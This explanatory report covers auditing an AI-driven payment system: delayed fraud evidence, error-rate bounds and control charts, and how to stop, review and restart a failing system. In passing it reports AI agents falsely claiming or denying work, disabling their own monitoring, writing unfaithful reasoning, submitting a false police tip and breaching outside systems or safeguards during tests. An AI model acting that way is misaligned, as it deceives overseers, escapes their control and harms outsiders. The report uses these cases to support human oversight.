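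Reviewers can also miss an error that is in the record if the record is long, like the five agents' 90 messages about presidents' birthplaces. Another task in the Magentic-UI study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants in those cases noticed.

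In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried shorter displays. People who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognized 39% of its wrong answers as wrong, compared with 65% for those who saw a checklist of what a correct answer required. The displays were tested on different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a good reason for auditors to decide a case themselves before reading how the system decided it.

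The third study tested a new display that combined a checklist with a list of the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Another 12 people judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Their average time to identify a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

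The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All these effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. One possible cause is that the checklist followed the agent's own record, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met.

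AI reviewers can react to records differently. Chen and colleagues had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with several requirements such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much checking they described in the accounts accompanying the recommendations. They wrote these accounts from templates rather than using logs of real work.

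Across 4,551 judgements, the AI reviewers caught nearly all the errors, even when the account included a false claim that the broken requirement had been verified. But they also rejected many correct recommendations. When the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, these false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced the problem, cutting false alarms for the worst-affected model from 96% to 65% with the most elaborate account. Two Anthropic models showed no clear trend as the accounts grew longer.

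Chen and colleagues calculate that if half the work is wrong, the detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Errors are much rarer in supplier payments. If 2% of payments were wrong, the same figures would mean that the detailed account produced about 206 extra false alarms per 1,000 payments and caught only 0.3 more errors, so a missed error would have to be over 700 times as bad.

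More text can also make an AI reviewer miss errors. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test in which an AI monitor missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the model's full written reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result, and other tests have found that written reasoning helps. A company that uses an AI reviewer should therefore test it on the company's own cases, with and without the written reasoning, and count missed errors and false alarms separately.

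### Why a system's own account is not independent evidence

A system's account of its decision can be honest and still mislead. If the system misreads 380 boxes on a delivery note as 400, it will probably explain that it paid for the 400 boxes delivered. The explanation repeats the error because it relies on the same misreading as the payment.

Evidence helps to the extent that it would look different if the decision were wrong. Suppose the system writes "price checked against contract" beside 98% of its correct payments and 90% of its wrong ones. If 2% of all payments are wrong, a payment with that note still has a 1.8% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that a clerk compares the price with the signed contract and finds a match for 98% of correct payments but only 5% of wrong ones. A payment that matches then has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

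Some accounts that AI systems give of their own actions are false. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) identifies pretending to have completed a task as one of the most common failures of models then in use. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had falsely denied making a change, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

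The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also be incomplete, even though it may seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. In a 2025 experiment described by Exame, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later researchers objected that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it, so counting mentions may exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is. An auditor would still have trouble finding the hint in the text.

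Newer models may leave even less written reasoning to read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that models in the institute's tests solved harder problems without writing out their working.

A reviewer can still use the system's account to decide where to look. If the account mentions a discount in clause 7, the reviewer can read that clause in the signed contract.

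## Deciding how much to leave automatic when evidence arrives late

Even a careful reviewer can't make a final judgment on a payment if the evidence against it has yet to appear. For example, a fraudster might copy a real supplier's invoice and change the bank details. The order and the delivery note match, so the payment looks right until the real supplier asks, four months later, why it hasn't been paid. The *outcome delay* is the time between a decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right. An audit that waits for such evidence shows how the system handled the fraud attempted four months ago.

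### How late the evidence arrives

The delay depends on who has to notice the error. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how long fraud reports took to reach the payments company Ant International. Of the reports about April and May 2026 transactions that had arrived by late October, 65.5% came within 30 days, 85.7% within 60 days and 95% within 95 days. These figures leave out later reports, so the true delays are somewhat longer.

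*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, assumes that about a third of victims' reports come from a fast group with a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest from a slow group with a median of five days. Fraud by a company's own employees takes much longer to surface. In the cases that examiners submitted for ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), billing schemes, such as invoices from a fake supplier, ran for a median of 14 months before anyone detected them.

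An error rate calculated too early will therefore be too low. If 8 of 400 audited payments are fraudulent and reports arrive at Ant's pace, staff will know of about 5 after a month and calculate an error rate of 1.25% instead of 2%. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), researchers randomly picked 20 accounts from 385 that their detector had flagged but that had no fraud label. About 15 months later, the platform had deactivated all 20.

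Leaving the unresolved payments out of the sample doesn't help either. Fraud leads to complaints and genuine payments usually don't, so the resolved cases would contain too many frauds. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) argues more generally that a delay alone only makes an estimate out of date. The estimate becomes biased when the chance of seeing a result depends on the result itself or on the system's decision, as with blocked payments.

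The usual solution is to judge only payments that are old enough. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) states that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. By then, about 98% of Ant's reports had arrived.

### What can change in the meantime

The system may change during those months even if the company leaves it alone. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, three were no longer available in the same way a year later. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still ran under the same dated name. But when Facchini gave it the same prompts, its overall pattern of favouring some founders over others had changed significantly. No single difference passed the strictest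 test, so the evidence supports only a change in the overall pattern.

*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that links each piece of evidence to the model, prompts and tools in use at the time, and gives a date by which someone must review it. Depending on its size, a change to the system may require nothing, a person's confirmation that the evidence still holds, or a new test. This only deals with changes the company knows about, so it can miss changes in how fraudsters operate.

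The company could also watch incoming invoices for signs of change while it waits. Solozobov tried this on about 590,000 online payments with artificial changes added. The monitoring detected every change in what the payments looked like, but it missed the changes that affected only their chance of being fraudulent.

### Why past audits cannot bound today's error rate

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no amount of past auditing can by itself guarantee a low current error rate. The proof applies to any rule that looks at past audit results and today's invoices and sometimes lets the system pay without review. It compares two possible worlds with identical records up to this moment. Every payment the system is about to make is right in one world and wrong in the other, but no results have come in yet to show the difference. The rule has the same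 information in both worlds, so it must make the same decision. If it lets the system pay, the error rate is 0% in one world and 100% in the other. The rule therefore can't guarantee that the current error rate is below 2%, or below any other limit short of 100%.

The second world is far-fetched, and most managers would be right to ignore it, but doing so means assuming that the error rate can't change that quickly. Deng's method requires managers to put a number on this assumption by stating the most that the error rate could rise in a given period, such as a day or a month.

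### Deng's method step by step

The method applies to a system that gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. The system approves payments with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and analysts decide the rest. The task is to find how far the two automatic score ranges can safely extend.

1. Before seeing any audit errors, managers set an error limit for approvals and another for blocks. They also fix the allowance for change, the period the evidence will come from, and up to 40 possible boundaries for each action.
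2. Every payment gets the same known chance of a random audit, such as 10%.
3. Staff use only audits whose results have had time to arrive.
4. For each possible boundary, they count the audits and errors in the region it would make automatic, and work out the average age of those audits.
5. They calculate an upper bound on the past error rate and add the allowance for the evidence's age. If the total is within the limit, the boundary qualifies.
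6. The system approves up to the highest qualifying approval boundary and blocks from the lowest qualifying blocking boundary. If the two regions overlap, automatic blocking is switched off for that period.
7. Analysts decide everything else. Their workload also includes the audits of automatic decisions.

If no boundary qualifies for an action, people take over that action completely.

The upper bound *U* after *k* errors in *n* audits is the error rate above *q* = *k*/*n* that solves:

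*n* × [*q* ln(*q*/*U*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *U*))] = ln(1/δ)

δ is the accepted probability of being misled by chance results. The part in square brackets measures how far the observed rate is from *U*, and its weight grows with the number of audits. If the audits find no errors, the equation reduces to the formula for error-free checks.

### What old evidence costs

If payments arrive evenly, the average age of the evidence is:

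mean age = *d* + (*W* − 1)/2

where *d* is the outcome delay and *W* is the number of periods pooled. With a delay of four months and three months of audits, the evidence is four, five and six months old, or five months on average. If managers allow for a rise of up to 0.2 percentage points a month, the allowance is 5 × 0.2, or 1 point.

That uses up half of the company's 2% limit, so the audits now have to show that the past error rate was below 1%. At 95% confidence, that takes 299 error-free checks instead of 149. An allowance of 1.5 points would raise the number to 598. Once the allowance reaches 2 points, no number of checks is enough.

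Pooling more months gives a larger sample but older evidence. The table shows the effect if the company checks 400 payments and finds 2 errors each month. It uses an ordinary 95% bound for a single test.

| Months pooled | Checks | Errors | Upper bound on past rate | Mean age | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2 | 1.57% | 4 months | 0.8 points | 2.37% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.98% | 5 months | 1.0 points | 1.98% |
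| 6 | 2,400 | 12 | 0.81% | 6.5 months | 1.3 points | 2.11% |

Only the three-month sample passes, and it counts only if managers chose three months before they saw the errors.

Getting results sooner can help more than checking more payments. If the company doubled its audits to 800 a month and found errors at the same rate, the three-month total would fall from 1.98% to about 1.81%. If it instead cut the delay to one month by phoning the suppliers in its sample to ask whether the money had arrived, the total would fall to 1.38%.

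### One decision in full

Deng works through one simulated decision for a single day with 3,267 payments, using historical data from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. The method tested whether it could approve every payment with a score of 0.0373 or less. In that region, 6,643 audits had known results, which were 15 days old on average. Of these audits, 85 had found fraud, a rate of 1.28% with an upper bound of 1.906%. The allowance was set at zero, so the total was also 1.906%. This was under the 2% limit, so the boundary qualified.

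The bound is well above 1.28% because the method tests many boundaries, for two actions, day after day. It divides a 5% total chance of error among all these tests, which leaves about 1 in 2,600 for this test. A single test at 95% confidence would have given a bound of about 1.65%.

The system approved 2,777 payments automatically. No blocking boundary qualified, so analysts had to decide the other 490. They also had to audit 308 of the automatic approvals, for a total of 798 human reviews, or 24.4% of the day's payments. The full data later showed that 41 of the automatic approvals (1.48%) were fraudulent.

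This decision depended heavily on the allowance being zero. The bound was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit, and the evidence was 15.21 days old, so the boundary would have failed if managers had allowed for a rise of more than about 0.006 points a day. They would then have had to try a lower boundary and send more payments to analysts.

It also depended on the audits being right. If reviewers had caught only four in five frauds, the audited payments would have contained about 106 frauds, not 85. The upper bound would then have been about 2.3%, over the limit.

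### Tests on three fraud datasets

Deng ran the method on IEEE-CIS and two other public datasets: ULB-Worldline, which covers two days of European card payments, and Elliptic++, which covers Bitcoin transactions. In each case the outcome delay was three periods and the allowance was zero.

| Dataset | Period | Limit for wrong approvals | Audit rate | Decided automatically | Human workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
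| IEEE-CIS | Day | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | Hour | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | Dataset's own time step | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The two percentages in each row add up to more than 100 because people also audit some of the automatic decisions. On average, the share of fraud among approved payments stayed within the limit in all three datasets, though only narrowly in Elliptic++, at 1.93%.

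Results varied widely around the averages. In the ULB data, automation ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which payments the random audits picked. The review workload in the same data also varied over time. The median was 35% of payments, but in at least one hour in twenty, people had to review every payment. A department with only enough analysts for the average workload would fall behind in those hours.

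These tests used old data with known answers. Deng simulated both the audits and the delay. Each audit revealed the dataset's own label, so the simulated reviewers never made a mistake. A real department would have to cope with reviewers' errors and with fraud that nobody ever reports.

The limits are also based on the number of errors, regardless of their size. In the ULB data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. In Elliptic++, the share of the money was far smaller than the share of transactions. A company could therefore stay within a 2% limit and still lose much more than 2% of its money, unless it also caps the size of automatic payments.

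### Why a moderate audit rate needs the least work

Deng varied the audit rate in a separate experiment on the IEEE-CIS data. The last column below is the published result. The split between the two kinds of work is calculated from that result, assuming that audits fall evenly on automatic and manual decisions.

| Audit rate | Share decided by people | Audits of automatic decisions | Total human workload |
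|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% means auditing another 4.7% of payments, but the extra evidence justifies automating another 8.5%. After that, most of the payments that can safely be automated already are, so raising the rate from 20% to 30% means auditing about another 9% of payments to automate only another 1%.

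The best audit rate depends on the error limit, the number of payments and the delay. With no delay, an audit rate of 20% gave the lowest workload for both the ULB and Elliptic++ data. A delay makes every audit less useful but doesn't reduce the work it takes. At a 20% audit rate, automation in Elliptic++ fell from 75.3% with no delay to 42.4% with a delay of seven time steps.

### How quickly automation disappears

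All of these results assume that the error rate isn't rising. Deng also tested larger allowances, expressed as a share of the error limit in each period. With a 2% limit, an allowance of 0.5% of the limit is 0.01 percentage points.

| Allowance per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
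| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the IEEE-CIS data, an allowance of 2.5% of the limit allows for a rise in the error rate of 0.05 percentage points a day. The evidence was about 15 days old, so the allowance took up 37% of the limit, and the upper bound on the past error rate had to be below about 1.25%. The payments approved with no allowance had an error rate of nearly 1.4%, so only a much smaller group with very low scores could still qualify. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the periods differ in length.

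A fourth test used BAF, a dataset of synthetic applications to open bank accounts, with a delay of one month. Deng specified beforehand that an allowance of 10% of the limit per month should send every application to a person, but the system still decided 99.2% of them automatically.

The evidence in that test was a month old, so the allowance took up a tenth of the limit, and the error rate was low enough to leave room for it. Automation would have stopped only if the allowance had taken up between 71% and 91% of the limit. This is a reason not to use the same percentage everywhere as a signal to stop, but it doesn't show that the bound was wrong.

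### Choosing the allowance

The method therefore depends on a number that may be impossible to estimate from the audits. Deng tried to do so using the early part of the three main datasets. Each period had so few audits that its error rate was very uncertain. The largest rise the data couldn't rule out was typically 8 to 16 times the error limit, and with an allowance that large, nothing could run automatically.

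An allowance that is too small or too large leads to wrong decisions. In a simulation, Deng applied the method to systems whose current error rate was slightly over the limit, such as 2.1% against a limit of 2%. The method wrongly authorised at most about 4% of them when the allowance matched the true rise in the error rate. This rose to as much as 61% when the allowance was half the true rise, and to nearly 100% with no allowance. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated these mistakes, but it also reduced the average chance of authorising a safe system from 29.5% to 1.2%.

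A long history of large audits can be a better starting point. CMS, the agency that runs the US health insurance programme Medicare, lists eleven years of estimated error rates in *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data*. The 2025 estimate of 6.55% covers claims submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. CMS (2026) published it on 15 January 2026, when those claims were about two years old on average.

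The upper end of the 2025 confidence interval is 7.2%, and the largest year-to-year rise was 1.2 points. Adding two such rises gives 9.6%, still below the 10% threshold in US law, but the next rise could be larger than any so far. Few companies have eleven years of audits of the same operation, and a new AI system has no audit history.

It may be easier for managers to do the calculation in reverse and ask how much change they could tolerate:

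largest tolerable rise per period = (limit − upper bound) / mean age

For the company's three-month sample, this is (2 − 0.98) / 5, or about 0.2 percentage points a month. Managers can then ask fraud investigators whether a faster rise is plausible. If it is, the company should shorten the delay or go back to approving the riskier payments before they are made.

### Whether simpler policies do as well

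Deng compared the method with two simpler policies on the same data. One sets the boundaries once, using early audits. The other updates them as audit results arrive but doesn't account for how old the evidence is. Each cell shows the share of automatic decisions, followed by the human workload.

| Policy | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundaries | 81.9% / 26.3% | 88.6% / 29.1% | 86.6% / 39.4% |
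| Updated boundaries, no allowance | 85.4% / 23.2% | 76.4% / 38.9% | 83.8% / 41.4% |
| Deng's method, allowance of zero | 84.4% / 24.1% | 67.4% / 46.0% | 81.3% / 43.1% |

Deng's method needed more human work than the updated boundaries in all three datasets, and more than the fixed boundaries in two. Deng attributes the extra work compared with the updated boundaries to taking the evidence's age into account. But the allowance was zero in this comparison, so the difference must come from other parts of the method, such as its statistical bound and its choice of which past audits to use.

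The extra work didn't clearly improve protection here either. In the IEEE-CIS data, the actual error rate exceeded the limit in 6.2% of periods under Deng's method, compared with 3.9% under the fixed boundaries and 8.2% under the updated ones. In Elliptic++, it exceeded the limit in about 20% of periods under all three. Some of these cases may be chance, because a small batch can have a higher error rate than the underlying one. Others may be real increases in the underlying rate, which an allowance of zero doesn't account for.

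The comparison therefore doesn't test the main reason for using the method, which is to withdraw automation when old evidence no longer supports it. Fixed boundaries did well on these datasets, but they would stay in place however much the fraud changed. For a small company, a reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed boundary, test it each month against audits whose results have arrived, and calculate how large a rise in fraud it could tolerate.

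## Noticing deterioration, stopping the system and repairing the damage

Suppose the payment system has made errors in about 1% of payments over the past year, half the permitted rate. Staff should then find about 4 errors among the 400 payments they check each month. In some months they will find 6 or 7 by chance, so they need a rule for deciding when a high count means the system has got worse.

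### Telling a change from chance

The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s for this purpose. Staff plot each month's count and raise an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations above the usual number. With *n* checks and a usual error rate *p*, the alarm line is:

*np* + 3 × √(*np*(1 − *p*))

For 400 checks and an expected error rate of 1%, the threshold is 4 + 3 × √3.96, or 9.97, so the alarm goes off at 10 errors.

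If nothing has changed, the chance of finding 10 or more errors in a month is about 0.8%, or about one false alarm every eleven years. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the chance of an alarm is about 28% each month, so detection takes about three and a half months on average. The doubled rate adds 200 wrong payments a month, so about 700 extra ones go out before the alarm. There is also a 10% chance that seven months pass without an alarm.

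Ten errors are a good enough reason to investigate, because they show that the system's error rate has very probably risen above its usual 1%. It would take 14 errors to show that the rate is over the 2% limit.

The usual error rate is an estimate. A year of audits with 48 errors in 4,800 checks is consistent with a true rate from about 0.7% to 1.3%. If the true rate had been 1.25% all along, there would be a false alarm about once every three years.

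A control chart considers each month separately, so it can miss a run of months that are all slightly bad. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the excesses. After finding *x* errors in month *t*, staff calculate:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 6)

Staff keep a running total, *S*, which starts at zero. Each month they add the number of errors found and subtract 6, setting *S* to zero if the result is negative. They raise the alarm when *S* reaches 5. The 6 is halfway between the 4 errors expected at the usual rate and the 8 expected at double that rate. Because *S* can't fall below zero, good months can't offset later errors and hide a decline. If staff find 7, 8, 6 and 9 errors in four months, the control chart raises no alarm, but *S* goes to 1, 3, 3 and then 6, which is above the alarm level.

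| True error rate | Average months to an alarm, control chart | Average months to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 128 | 181 |
| 1.5% | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 3% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

With these settings, the cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms than the control chart and detects small, lasting increases sooner. It is slightly slower to detect large jumps, because it takes 11 errors in one month to reach 5 from zero. When the error rate doubles, the two methods' detection times differ by only about two weeks. Checking 1,000 payments a month would help more. The control chart would then signal at 20 errors and detect a doubling in about 1.9 months on average, but the checking would take 150 more hours a month.

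Both charts include only errors that reviewers can see. If a fraud takes four months to discover, the company has to add four months to every figure in the table.

### Faster signals and how they mislead

Other signs of trouble arrive within days, but none of them measures the error rate.

| Signal | When it arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Days after a payment is due | Underpaid suppliers complain, and overpaid ones often don't |
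| Payments returned by banks | Within days | They reveal closed or invalid accounts, but not a valid account that belongs to the wrong person |
| Appeals against blocked payments | Days or weeks later | An easier appeal form brings more appeals even if the system is no worse |
| Staff overrides | Same day | Staff override more when they distrust a new system, and less when they are busy |
| Changes in incoming invoices | At once | Many changes are harmless, and fraud can increase while invoices look the same |

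These signals are most useful for deciding when to run a targeted audit. If returned payments jump from 5 a day to 25, someone should look at those 25 the same afternoon instead of waiting for the monthly count.

But somebody has to be responsible for acting on the signals. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the warning emails, and AI agents can ignore warnings too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. An AI model labelled the runs, and the study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often a warning prevents a failure. The findings are still a reason to send warnings to a person as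 well as to the agent.

### Starting the evidence again after a change

Suppose the old version of the payment system made 44 errors in 4,400 checks over eleven months. The company then installs a new model, and staff find 16 errors in 400 checks the next month. The new version's error rate is 4%, twice the 2% limit, but pooling all twelve months gives 60 errors in 4,800 checks, or 1.25%, which is within the limit.

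The company should therefore count errors from zero when it adopts a new version or switches to another vendor's model. Until new evidence builds up, it can check more payments, require approval for more of the large ones and keep spending caps low. A full restart after every minor change, such as a new colour on the invoice screen, would be wasteful, but a new prompt might matter.

Sometimes the company won't know that anything has changed. According to a status notice quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), a bug at Anthropic lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a greater impact in the last week. Customers were using the same model under the same name throughout.

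One protection is to run 200 old invoices with known answers through the system every day. If a bug spoils 1% of answers, each day's test has about an 87% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. This test can't reveal problems with new kinds of invoice, so it doesn't replace the audit.

### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the police web page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting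 forms.

Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. It also ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

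The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. This prevented harm, but it also meant that nobody complained. An operation that sends emails or forms to strangers can have the same problem, because recipients may not notice an error or know whom to tell. One remedy is a daily list of everything the system has sent outside the organisation, with an alert whenever the system does something for the first time. With such a list, Anthropic could have noticed the police tip form the next morning.

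Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems true of the tip, but only because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. The case is also a single form from a test, not from a business operation, so it does not show how often agents do this.

In an earlier series of incidents, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic took much longer to notice the incidents than to stop the tests. The first incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing the records of past tests on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day.

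### Stopping, repairing and restarting

An organisation should decide in advance who can stop a system and when, because there will be no time to discuss it during a failure. The payments company might adopt these rules:

| Step | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce permissions | An alarm on either chart, or a jump in complaints or returned payments | Accounts supervisor on duty |
| Stop all automatic payments | The daily cap is reached, money goes to an unapproved account, or 3 of 20 extra checks find errors | An automatic control or the supervisor |
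| Switch to the fallback | The stop will last more than a day | Head of accounts |
| Find the cause | Any confirmed alarm | Engineer and an accountant together |
| Start a look-back review | Staff know the cause, or five working days have passed | Finance director |
| Compensate | Staff confirm an error | Head of accounts, under written rules |
| Restart | The repaired system passes its tests | Finance director |

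The supervisor should be able to stop the system without asking anyone. Pausing it for a day delays about 1,000 payments, and most of those invoices won't be due yet. Restarting too early can be much more expensive, so a more senior person should decide when to restart.

#### A fallback that staff can run

The company can't go back to checking every payment by hand. It has 1,000 payments a day, and at 15 minutes each, six clerks working eight-hour days can check only 192. They should start with invoices due this week and those from suppliers who would struggle without the money. An older rule-based program might handle repeat invoices for fixed amounts.

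Staff also need to use a fallback regularly, or they will forget how to run it. If the company keeps 5% of its suppliers on the old process as a comparison group, its clerks stay in practice by handling those suppliers' payments, about 50 a day.

#### Finding the cause

Staff can begin by sorting the errors by date, supplier, invoice format and software version. They should also look well before the error became visible. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

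Going back to an earlier state may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. At Knight Capital, removing the new code from the healthy servers increased the losses.

Restoring an agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent, and the agent may pay the same invoice again. Ordinary software can prevent duplicate payments by giving each request a unique key and refusing any key it has already seen. But an AI agent may write the request differently the second time, so the key may not match. The company should check every payment against the bank's record before letting a restored agent send it.

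#### The look-back review

A *look-back review* re-examines past decisions after someone finds a fault, so that the organisation can correct those the fault affected. Michigan had to do this with past findings of unemployment fraud. The review should go back to when the fault began, including decisions made before the alarm. If the payment system's error rate doubled three and a half months ago, the review would cover about 70,000 payments, and checking them all would take 17,500 hours.

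Knowing the cause makes the task manageable. Suppose the system has been ignoring credit notes, the documents suppliers send to reduce a bill, and 1,500 of those payments involved a credit note. Staff can check all 1,500 in 375 hours. They should also check a random 400 of the other payments. If credit notes were the only problem, they should find about 4 errors in that sample, and 10 or more would suggest a second fault.

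For AI agents, much of this searching has to be automatic. Anthropic scanned 481 million records to find four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which would help narrow any further search.

#### Compensation and notice

The company should pay underpaid suppliers the balance and any late fee without waiting for them to ask, since many won't know about the error. It should ask overpaid suppliers for refunds, but give them time if the error was large and they have already spent the money. As soon as staff confirm the fault, they should tell people outside the company who may need to protect themselves, even if the investigation continues. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after discovering the false tip.

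#### Testing before the restart

The repaired system should first handle the cases it got wrong. After its October review, Anthropic used the reported cases to test new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions, and the tools blocked every case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. This test is necessary but easy, because engineers can design a repair around cases they already know. Anthropic sensibly kept its restrictions on live internet access until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable.

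The payments company could show its engineers half of the 1,500 credit-note payments and keep the other half to test the repair. If the system passes, it can restart with a tenth of its usual payments and low spending caps. Staff restart the error count from zero after the repair, as they would after any other change to the system.

### Whether human correction improves results

This whole procedure assumes that people make better decisions than the system when they step in. Field experiments in retail suggest this is true only for some decisions.

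Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override an automated tool's recommendations about which parts to keep in which stores. For each of 4,397 products, the tool's recommendation was final in a random 15% of the 2,815 stores, and the merchants decided in the other 85%. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely explanation is that merchants know things about a new product that don't yet show up in its short sales history, whereas the data on an old product already contain most of what matters.

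At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers can lower the price further, but they apply the same discount in every country. To test these overrides, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some at random without telling the managers who had proposed them, as they report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024).

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. It included only the half of the managers' changes that a forecast had rated worst. Blocking them cut revenue by 60% but raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit probably looks so large because the baseline profit was close to zero, with half of the group making money and half losing it.

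The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered 650,000 products and blocked every override by managers. Sales of the products that managers had wanted to change fell by 39%, but the effect on profit was not statistically significant. Blocking the overrides that the forecast rated better than average reduced profit. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should use the forecast to block only the poor overrides.

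Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but a company has little reason to invent a finding that its own managers lose money. A bigger concern is that the study lasted only two weeks. Managers often discount clothes to clear stock before the season ends, and the cost of unsold stock may not show up that soon.

In a third experiment, reported in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sometimes they knew of a better solution, and sometimes the instructions were too hard to follow exactly. The experiment is easy to misread as evidence on whether overrides help.

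The researchers built an algorithm that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the old one. The new algorithm reduced switching on the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time by 4.5%, according to the journal abstract of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. The experiment shows that a record of overrides can help engineers improve a system. It doesn't measure the value of letting workers override, because both groups were free to do so.

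All three experiments measured ordinary performance, but organisations also keep people involved to catch rare disasters. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes an automatic pricing failure that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who prevents one such failure could make up for many poor overrides, and a two-week experiment would probably not include a failure of this kind.

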